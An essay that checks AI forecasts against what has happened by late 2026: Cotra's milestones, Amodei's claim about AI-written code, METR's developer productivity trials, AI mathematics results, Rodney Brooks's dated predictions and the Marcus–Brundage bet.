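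The question may be hard to settle. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) said that the best models had effectively reached the top of METR's scale, because METR had no tasks long enough to find their limit. He gave a doubling time of about four months since mid-2024.

Other forecasters had expected less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring panel survey, experts forecast that the longest 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters forecast 3.5 hours. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about six hours by then.

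Cotra published numerical forecasts in January, with a range for some of them. They stand as follows in early October:

| Measure for end of 2026 | Cotra's median | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon that METR reports | 24 hours | "At least 16 hours" in May, above which METR calls its measurements unreliable |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 167 in September |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | Probably already higher |
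| Americans naming technology as top problem | 2% | No rise by mid-2026 |

Cotra's time-horizon forecast implied a doubling about every five months, and by early March she thought it was clearly too low. It may never be formally proven wrong, because METR can't reliably report a figure above 24 hours without new tasks. Axios reported in late September that OpenAI's revenue was near $70 billion. That report and the one about Anthropic relied on unnamed sources, but if they are right, the two companies' combined revenue has passed Cotra's median by about $25 billion. Wiblin had expected it to exceed $200 billion by the end of the year. That would still be within Cotra's range, since she gave a 20% chance to more than $300 billion.

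Cotra also described ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing five of them by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of doing each of the other five. In August she checked them in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Area | Likely task (80%) | Unlikely task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
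| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality: possible by December |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

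The outcome of the mathematics paper forecast is ambiguous. AI had settled more than a dozen open conjectures and other research questions, but several people told her that it couldn't yet explain the work well enough to write the paper alone. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she considered the forecast beaten in spirit.

Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, helped with the scoring, and she overruled Fable on at least one task. She warned that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which AI tends to do best. She thought AI was furthest from managing the wedding, the least clearly specified task.

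In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI. After the August check she said that she shouldn't raise such probabilities just because the easier milestones had come early.

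## Deadlines for 2025 set by AI executives and enthusiasts

Cotra and the AI Futures Project graded their own forecasts, but most people who set dates for AI never go back to them, so others have to. Jessica Taylor, who does this every year, graded twelve claims about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions*. She judged one correct and one partly correct. Nine of the other ten overestimated AI progress. The tenth was her own guess from 2023 that AI would still fail at simple word puzzles like one she described. She marked it false because she had underestimated models trained to reason.

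Taylor warns that this sample is biased, because people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect striking progress. Suppose a thousand people guess a year-end benchmark score and their guesses center on the right answer. If only the fifty with the highest guesses post them online, nearly every published guess will be too high. AI Digest avoided some of this bias by asking all its respondents the same questions, and some of their benchmark forecasts were too high and others too low.

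The count of nine misses out of twelve therefore covers only some widely repeated claims and can't be used to measure how much AI optimists overestimate in general.

### Musk and the $10 million offer

Elon Musk wrote on X in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", and Taylor graded this version of the forecast. Musk repeated it in April in an interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*).

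The fullest record of Musk's reasoning is in Marcus's open letter in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk had said that the hardware dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every nine months, with software breakthroughs on top. At that rate there would be about 200 times as much hardware by the end of 2025. Musk was extrapolating a trend in hardware, and he didn't explain how much more intelligent AI would become with 200 times as much of it.

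Marcus, who had already challenged Musk to a bet on AGI in 2022, offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong. Damion Hankejh, an investor, raised the offer to $10 million. In a follow-up a few days later, Marcus said he had not heard from Musk. The Wall Street Journal had asked Musk's representatives about the bet and got no reply. Traders on a prediction market gave a 93% chance that Musk wouldn't accept.

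Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he doubted his own forecast. Someone who thinks an event is more likely than not should welcome an even-money bet on it, but $10 million was a trivial sum to Musk and losing would have been embarrassing.

Musk and Marcus never agreed on resolution criteria either. Marcus took Musk to mean an AI that could do any intellectual work that any person can do, so Marcus could win by naming one such task that the best people could do and AI couldn't. He listed eleven things ordinary people do that he doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025, and three that only exceptional people do, such as making a Nobel-caliber discovery. Several of the eleven, like cleaning an unfamiliar house, need a robot, and Musk could have objected that they don't test intelligence. That objection wouldn't apply to another of the eleven, writing a persuasive legal brief without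 inventing any cases.

Taylor graded Musk's claim "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. A system can beat nearly everyone at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. The claim was plainly false as Marcus read it, but closer to true on a looser reading in which AI only had to beat any given person on most written tests.

In 2025 Musk said that "digital superintelligence", which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, would come "next year for sure". That deadline was a year later than his previous one, and he was more certain of it.

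### Amodei and 90% of the code

In a public interview on March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He expected programmers to still decide what an application should do, settle its overall design and judge whether it was secure.

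Press reports made the forecast stronger. Three days later, Fortune (2025) described it as covering 90% of "all the code produced", and in a photo caption Amodei's "may" became a statement that AI would be writing all code within a year. Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant, and the phrase he used to introduce the forecast, "what we are finding", could refer to Anthropic or to programming in general.

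The later deadline passed on September 10, 2025. That month Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, and Amodei said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

The most careful assessment is Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by an AI safety group about seven months after the forecast. It gives three different answers, depending on what counts:

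- On a minority of Anthropic's teams, AI wrote around 90% of the merged code, meaning code accepted into a shared codebase.
- Across the whole company, AI's share of merged code was probably nearer 50%.
- With every useful line included, even scripts that someone ran once and threw away, the share was probably closer to 90%.

These estimates are based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them. Amodei was wrong by the second measure, which is closest to what most people mean by the code a programmer has written.

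The assessment also turns his range into a probability. If his middle estimate was 4.5 months, he was about 65% confident of reaching 90% within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42. Someone who had put the chance at 25% would have earned about one bit of credit from him, the same as Yudkowsky did from Christiano over the Olympiad gold.

The AI-written share of Anthropic's code kept rising. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Amodei was right that the share was about to climb steeply, but the company-wide average was probably still below 90% eight months after his deadline.

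Other companies were further behind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2025 that well over 30% of the code checked in there involved AI suggestions that engineers had accepted, which is a looser measure than the share of lines AI wrote. In January, Fortune (2026) put AI's share of code at 20% to 40% in most businesses other than Anthropic. Amodei's forecast was wrong by a wide margin if it is read as covering all code.

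Amodei has since told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin may be fair for a forecast made years ahead, but it's too wide for one with a three-month window.

Even if the 90% figure were correct, it wouldn't show how much AI was helping. A company could be producing ten times as much code as before, or the same amount with its programmers typing a tenth of it. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. And if a programmer spends 30% of the week typing code, a tool that did all of it instantly would make the whole job only about 1.4 times as fast. Taylor marked the forecast false for this reason, saying that the number of lines isn't the relevant measure.

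### METR's trial of coding tools

A better measure is how long the same work takes with and without AI. The best-known test is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR, which also produced the time-horizon measurements, ran the experiment between February and June 2025, around the time of Amodei's forecast.

The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. On average, these developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose, for each task, whether to let the developer use any AI tools or to prohibit generative AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used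 Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each.

The team also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for better predictions.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed | Time for a task that takes one hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
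| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

Everyone was wrong about the direction of AI's effect, including the developers after they had done the work. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

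Becker and colleagues checked 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked in large, complicated codebases. The AI lacked their unwritten knowledge, and its suggestions were unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of them. Developers also wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, yet took longer, which is another reason to distrust the share of lines written by AI as a measure of progress.

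Becker and colleagues stress the result's limits. Sixteen people is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. A newcomer to a project, or someone starting one from scratch, might gain a lot from the same tools. So the trial is good evidence against the forecasts people made about it, but fairly weak evidence about programmers in general and even weaker evidence about later models.

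The follow-up, which METR (2026) described in February, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from August 2025 onward. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include a 9% slowdown, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because AI had become so popular that the experiment was becoming unreliable. Some developers wouldn't take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were the tasks where AI would have helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Others ran several AI agents at once and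 couldn't say how long any single task had taken.

A survey avoids these problems but relies on the kind of judgment that failed in the first trial. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. They put the increase in speed at three times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers had been.

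Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the effect of AI coding agents from output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, all his models implied that the agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that the code was as concise, although the tools have changed a great deal since.

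### A Millennium Prize problem and Humanity's Last Exam

Two of the claims in Taylor's list had clearer criteria. In one, an X user predicted that an AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic subjects, by the end of 2025. Taylor gives the best score as 37.2%, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The other came from Aidan McLau, who in 2024 gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven such problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. By the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, and they had done it without AI. McLau's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36.

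On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled a second, the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, and a version in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. In the proof, an outside force pushes the fluid, which two of the institute's four versions of the problem allow. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the institute said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it won't consider a prize until a proof has been in print for two years.

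That was a little over eight months after McLau's deadline, and the model wasn't from the o-series. OpenAI had set it to work on all six unsolved problems a week before the announcement. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Since the team didn't expect this a week ahead, eight months is a small error for an outsider predicting in 2024.

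On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organizations certified it the next day. Alpöge chose the approach, but he has said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he hasn't yet mastered all of the mathematics. It is therefore harder to settle how much credit Claude deserves than whether the proof is correct.

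### Wrong or early

McLau and an X user known as Teortaxes both seem to have predicted the right events too early. Teortaxes expected a model as good as o3, small enough to run in 256 gigabytes of memory, by the third quarter of 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model about as good as o3 in the fourth quarter, and Taylor marked the forecast "False, but close".

Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. The 2026 proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, suggest that such programs now exist, but OpenAI and Anthropic built them.

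Another X user wrote in 2025 that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Nothing close to that happened, and because the claim was about jobs, a better agent a year later wouldn't make it correct. Amodei's forecast was also wrong if he meant everyone, though it was only early if he was talking about Anthropic.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, and Marcus cited this advice in 2022 in criticizing deep learning. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only the reading of scans, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

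Forecasters who miss a deadline can say they were just early, since almost any forecast of progress will come true if people wait long enough. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions a year and grades them twelve months later. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. It says the misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It marked this a miss and kept that grade after the prediction later came true.

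The AI Futures Project scores forecasts by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. By this method, if Amodei expected AI to write 90% of Anthropic's code in 4.5 months and it still wrote less than that after 14, progress ran at less than a third of his predicted pace. The group estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in its own scenario. Musk's forecast can't be scored this way until someone builds the system he described.

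## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions and yearly scorecards

Unlike most skeptics, Rodney Brooks gives dates for his predictions, so they can be checked against a deadline. Brooks, a roboticist, once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He now works at Robust.AI, which builds warehouse robots. On January 1, 2018, he published three tables of dated predictions, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

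Brooks thinks robots will be useful, but he is skeptical about how fast that will happen and how much a good demonstration shows. In a September 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) called the present a golden age for putting robots to work, partly because phones and electric scooters have made cameras, motors and batteries cheap.

Each prediction takes one of three forms, which Brooks (2019) explains in *Predictions Scorecard*, his first review:

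- **NET** (no earlier than) a year means the event won't happen before that year.
- **BY** a year means it will have happened by then.
- **NIML** (not in my lifetime) means it won't happen before 2050.

He colors a date green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. His eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), concluded that the predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. In late July, he graded seven more dates early and retired the long tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026). That left 19 predictions open, five of them NIML.

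| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | He credits language models, in 2023; disputed |
| Investors want more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | Happened sooner; he marked himself too pessimistic |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops | NET 2021 or 2022 (his copies differ) | He counts it as correct; disputed |
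| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in an area | NET 2032 | Waymo offered something close by the end of 2024; disputed |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Called correct early |
| A city closes a sizable area to human drivers | NET 2027, BY 2031 | First date called correct early; he thinks the second is in danger |
| A conversational agent with long-term context | Demonstration NET 2023, deployed 2025 | He marked himself too optimistic |
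| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Demonstration NET 2026, product NET 2030, cheap product NET 2035 | No demonstration by January 2026 |
| A robot that helps the elderly with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | Called correct early |
| A robot that carries a package from the van into the house | Demonstration NET 2025, deployed NET 2028 | No demonstration; second date called correct early |

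### Why he expects delay

Brooks's first reason is that deployment takes far longer than demonstration. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware needs longer. Reshaping the world economy takes over fifty years of use at scale, but hype can build up in months. He argues that forecasters go wrong when they see a laboratory field improving every six months and expect factories and customers to change as quickly.

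His second reason is that people see one good performance and infer a general ability. A person who can do a somersault can also cross a cluttered room, so viewers assume the same of a robot. But Brooks points out that engineers train dancing robots for the exact floor and walls in the video, and that a towel on the floor could make them fail. Brooks (2021) made a similar complaint about text in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, comparing GPT-3 to a ouija board because people saw in it the intelligence they wanted to see.

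The first reason has exceptions, and Brooks says he didn't foresee a large one in a field he was tracking. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. Programming tools may be another exception, given how fast Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose, although Anthropic makes Claude and measured the share itself. Brooks accepts that coding assistants have made real progress but calls the field narrow.

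When a reader asked whether generative AI was shortening these cycles, Brooks answered that everyone in his historical examples had also believed that "this time is different". Caplan makes the same argument about overpromising technologies, and the flaw in both versions is that they provide no way to recognize an exception early.

### Testing the reasons on driverless cars

Brooks's argument that technology arrives later than predicted is strongest against the car industry's forecasts. In 2017 he collected about twenty forecasts by executives of when self-driving cars would arrive. By January 2026 eighteen of the forecast dates had passed, and Brooks judged that none of those forecasts had come true. Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one that existed at the end of that year. There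 were none.

Self-driving technology is old. Brooks first heard a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Waymo, Google's sister company, now leads the American market. It served five cities at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten by the end of 2026. In August 2025 it had about 1,800 cars by one estimate, 800 of them in San Francisco. A year later, according to Brooks, it had a license for about 4,000 there.

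In May 2026 Waymo cut back freeway driving after several safety incidents, and on July 4 its cars contributed to an hours-long traffic jam in San Francisco. Amazon's Zoox runs smaller services in San Francisco and Las Vegas. Brooks says Tesla's taxis still have a human driver in the car or in another car behind it. All of these accounts of 2026 come from Brooks, who has a reputation at stake.

Brooks's forecast for fifty cities looks well judged. If Waymo reaches ten cities this year and keeps doubling every year, it will have 20 at the end of 2027, 40 at the end of 2028 and 80 at the end of 2029. An extrapolator would expect it to pass fifty in 2029, a year after the earliest date Brooks allowed. He also made his prediction harder to get right by agreeing to count services that rely on remote human help.

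Brooks is less generous on the other two taxi items. In October 2020 Waymo opened a taxi service to the public in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, with nobody in the driver's seat. He refused to count it because remote staff were overseeing the cars. He had already written in January 2019 that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely", but it is unclear whether remote staff who advise a car are operating it.

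The date of this item also changed, from NET 2022 in the 2019 and 2021 reviews to NET 2021 in the 2022 and 2026 reviews, though Brooks says he has never changed the original text. This is probably a copying error, and it makes his forecast look weaker than it was, because NET 2021 is easier to satisfy.

The bigger dispute is about driverless taxis that go anywhere within an area, which Brooks expected no earlier than 2032. At the start of 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before his earliest date. He put it in a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that appear to have happened but aren't what companies had promised. He left it out of his July 2026 count of open predictions, so he evidently considers it settled.

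Brooks has good evidence that people help run driverless cars. Waymo staff send instructions to stuck cars, and the company pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Some sent requests for staff to confirm what to do, and the company admitted that a backlog of these requests had added to the congestion. Nobody outside the companies knows how often cars request help, though Brooks reports a belief that it is every few miles.

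Still, his 2018 note described this item only as what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do. Most passengers would say Waymo now does nearly the same thing without a driver, so an outside grader would probably mark the forecast too pessimistic. Remote help matters more for his argument about cost, because a service that needs many staff may never be much cheaper than a taxi.

### The next big thing after deep learning

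Brooks predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers on it. He now considers large language models to be that next big thing. ChatGPT made them famous in 2023, and Google researchers had published the key paper, on an architecture called the transformer, in June 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the year.

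But language models are a form of deep learning. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) noted that every candidate so far, including transformers, derived from deep learning. If nothing else arrived, Brooks wrote, he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade". Two years later he gave himself a good one. By the standard he set in advance, the forecast failed, or at least remains open until the end of 2027.

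Brooks therefore read "driverless" strictly and "beyond deep learning" loosely, and in each case the opposite reading would have lost him a point. He was also lenient in scoring his prediction that the popular press would be running stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. He counted an article in The Economist about AI's limitations, though saying that AI has limitations is a much milder claim.

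Brooks doesn't always grade himself favorably. He blamed frustration for his error about investors. He also said he had been too optimistic about conversational agents, although a lenient grader could have given him partial credit because ChatGPT can save notes between conversations.

### What "no earlier than" does to the record

The driving and robotics tables contain 39 dates. Of these, 28 are NET and four are NIML, so those 32 can be proven wrong only if the predicted event happens too soon. Six are BY dates, and one, on academic criticism of deep learning, was BY 2017, which had already ended when Brooks published the list.

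A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast gets the same grade however long after the given date the event happens. Brooks predicted that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, which some readers in 2018 thought was absurdly pessimistic. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so the forecast is correct, but Brooks himself calls it "probably wildly optimistic". He would have earned the same green mark if he had written "no earlier than 2040".

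Brooks graded seven dates early in July 2026. All six NET dates were correct, but he missed the one BY date, for suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026. One company had paused its flights to build a new vehicle, and the other had shifted its focus to the Moon. He also expects to miss his BY 2031 date for a city without human drivers, unless Singapore achieves it in time.

Brooks also treats some NET dates as estimates. In July he wrote that his dates for home robots, NET 2030 and NET 2035, were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one. Late arrival can't make a "no earlier than" forecast wrong, so he must have expected the robots around those dates. If the NET dates are read as estimates, his list contains many more errors, nearly all of them too optimistic.

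Some of Brooks's correct forecasts are also weak evidence about technology. He had predicted that self-parking garages and special freeway lanes for driverless cars wouldn't appear before certain dates. In the Econlib interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, he had said that driverless cars would start in special areas with their own rules, but companies tried to replace human drivers on ordinary streets instead. Brooks asked whether he deserved credit for predicting delays to things that nobody was building.

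No-earlier-than (NET) forecasts are informative when many people expect the event sooner, as the car executives did in 2017, and Brooks was far closer to the truth than they were. They are much less useful for comparing him with a forecaster who assumed that little would change. He also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check his calibration. If he was about 90% confident in each NET date, roughly one in ten of the events should happen before its date.

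His table also leaves out remarks he made elsewhere. In January 2021 Brooks wrote that GPT-3's random rants "will not let it be part of any serious product". Within six months GitHub had previewed Copilot, a coding assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3. In January 2024 he warned that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner, but it has not come.

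Outside reviews of Brooks's predictions have been favorable but brief. In his Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, Hiltzik (2024) thought the predictions had aged very well. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) called most of them "spot-on". Neither graded the list item by item, and as of October 2026 nobody else appears to have done so.

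### The predictions for 2036

In March 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the decade to January 1, 2036, on quantum computers, self-driving cars, humanoid robots, new kinds of neural network, and language models. He predicted that Waymo and Zoox will decide whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and that no other company matters. The five predictions have no intermediate dates, and Brooks (2025) notes in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that they do not cover what happens after the decade ends.

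Brooks predicts that the dexterity of humanoid robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will be unsafe near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems. He thinks companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching robots the wrong thing. By his account, the danger from a falling robot grows with roughly the cube of its weight. Makers have responded with lighter robots, but they are too weak to help an elderly person out of bed.

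Brooks also disputes a forecast by the head of one robot company that humanoids will be in 10% of American homes by 2030, a pace he considers many times faster than that of any earlier technology. Marcus cites Brooks in support of his own forecast that home robots will be mostly demonstrations in 2026. So far the evidence favors Brooks and Marcus, since no robot is known to have met even the dishwasher milestone in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet.

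"Pathetic" will be hard to judge, however, and Brooks has said that dexterity may improve a lot and still be pathetic. He also expects companies to put wheels and simple grippers on their robots and keep calling them humanoids. If he is right, the argument in 2036 will resemble the one about Waymo, with buyers satisfied by a machine that isn't what its makers promised.

Brooks predicts that useful language models will be able to explain which data led to which outputs, and that companies will compete over the mechanisms that keep models "boxed in". The prediction about competition was already coming true when he reviewed it in January 2026, and he gave coding assistants as an example. The hand-written rules in Claude Code, which Marcus reads as a victory for symbolic AI, would also fit. The prediction about explaining outputs is harder to meet. Google's Gemini can attach links to its answers,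 but a link that supports an answer doesn't show which training data produced it.

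## Bets still open in late 2026

Brooks's latest predictions run to 2036. The best-known open bet between a skeptic and an AI optimist ends on December 31, 2027. Gary Marcus made it with Miles Brundage on December 30, 2024, two months after Brundage left OpenAI.

### What Marcus and Brundage agreed

If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can do fewer, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from Marcus's earlier challenges and left out anything that needs a robot. In shortened form, the AI must:

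1. watch a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions;
2. read a new novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive, including what the text only implies;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries, up to the standard of The New York Times, with no obvious made-up facts;
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it;
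5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert;
7. write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction;
8. write Oscar-caliber screenplays;
9. make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel caliber;
10. turn arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

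The AI must do tasks 7 to 9 with little or no human help. The two men expect ordinary adults to manage tasks 1 to 4 and experts to manage 5 and 6. They put the other four at the limit of what the most capable people can do.

Both men must agree on the judges, who may consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges will rule on whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if nobody has attempted it, but the judges will then have to estimate how an attempt would have gone. The tasks can't be split among ten unrelated systems, though the judges may allow a system some tailoring for each task and will decide how much.

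At these odds, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is about 91%, and Marcus if his is about 9%. After publishing the terms, they added a note that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and that readers shouldn't infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Both also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charity. This reduces what each man can gain or lose in the same proportion, so the break-even points don't change, but the bet is weaker evidence of how confident each man is.

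If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, AI would need about an 89% chance on each to have a 91% chance of doing at least eight. They aren't equally hard, and Marcus wins if any three fail. Even if AI were certain to do everything except the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, Brundage would still need one of those three. If they were independent, each would need a 55% chance to bring him to 91%. One reader commented that these tasks verge on superintelligence and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

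Metaculus users agreed with that reader. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss on the stated terms was about $16,000.

### The ten tasks in 2026

Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor graded the prediction correct, saying AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not four of the tasks. In September 2025, a market listed on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* still gave a 28% chance that some AI would solve more than four that year. If Taylor was right, Brundage started 2026 needing AI to solve about seven more tasks in two years.

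**Novels and films.** The works must be new because a model can talk about a famous book by repeating what people have written about it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2022) gave the example of LaMDA, a Google language model that discussed *Les Misérables*. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave a 99% chance that AI would pass a similar test on novels before 2030. Films are harder to judge because there is no standard test of whether an AI knows when to laugh. In both tasks the AI must avoid making anything up, so an otherwise excellent summary could fail because of one invented scene.

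The obituary and legal brief tasks both depend on whether AI has stopped inventing facts, and Marcus has long said it won't. A program can look up every case in a brief and delete any that don't exist, but it is harder to catch a real case that doesn't support the argument. Lawyers have submitted AI-written filings with invented precedents, but nobody had checked those filings, and the bet's judges have to consider the best system that $1 million of computing can provide. For the obituaries, the wording rules out only "obvious" hallucinations, so the judges may have more trouble deciding whether they are "engaging".

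**Video games.** The bet requires AI to learn only the basics of new games, so AI's failure to match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 in Ajeya Cotra's August review doesn't hurt Brundage much. Its success at Pokémon doesn't help him much either, because players have been writing guides to Pokémon for decades.

**Code.** Coding agents are the field's clearest practical success, but few programmers would call 10,000 lines of any software bug-free. At one bug per thousand lines, 10,000 lines have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing none. An even chance would require no more than about one bug per 14,000 lines. AI has also failed less demanding tests. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher had Claude Code copy an interactive web interface for a complex economic model. The copy worked, but it had too many factual errors and missing parts to be usable. The researcher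 gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try by the end of 2026, and 50% by late 2027, close to the bet's deadline. Marcus probably wins this task if the judges take "bug-free" literally, but Brundage has a much better chance if they take it to mean code as good as a professional's.

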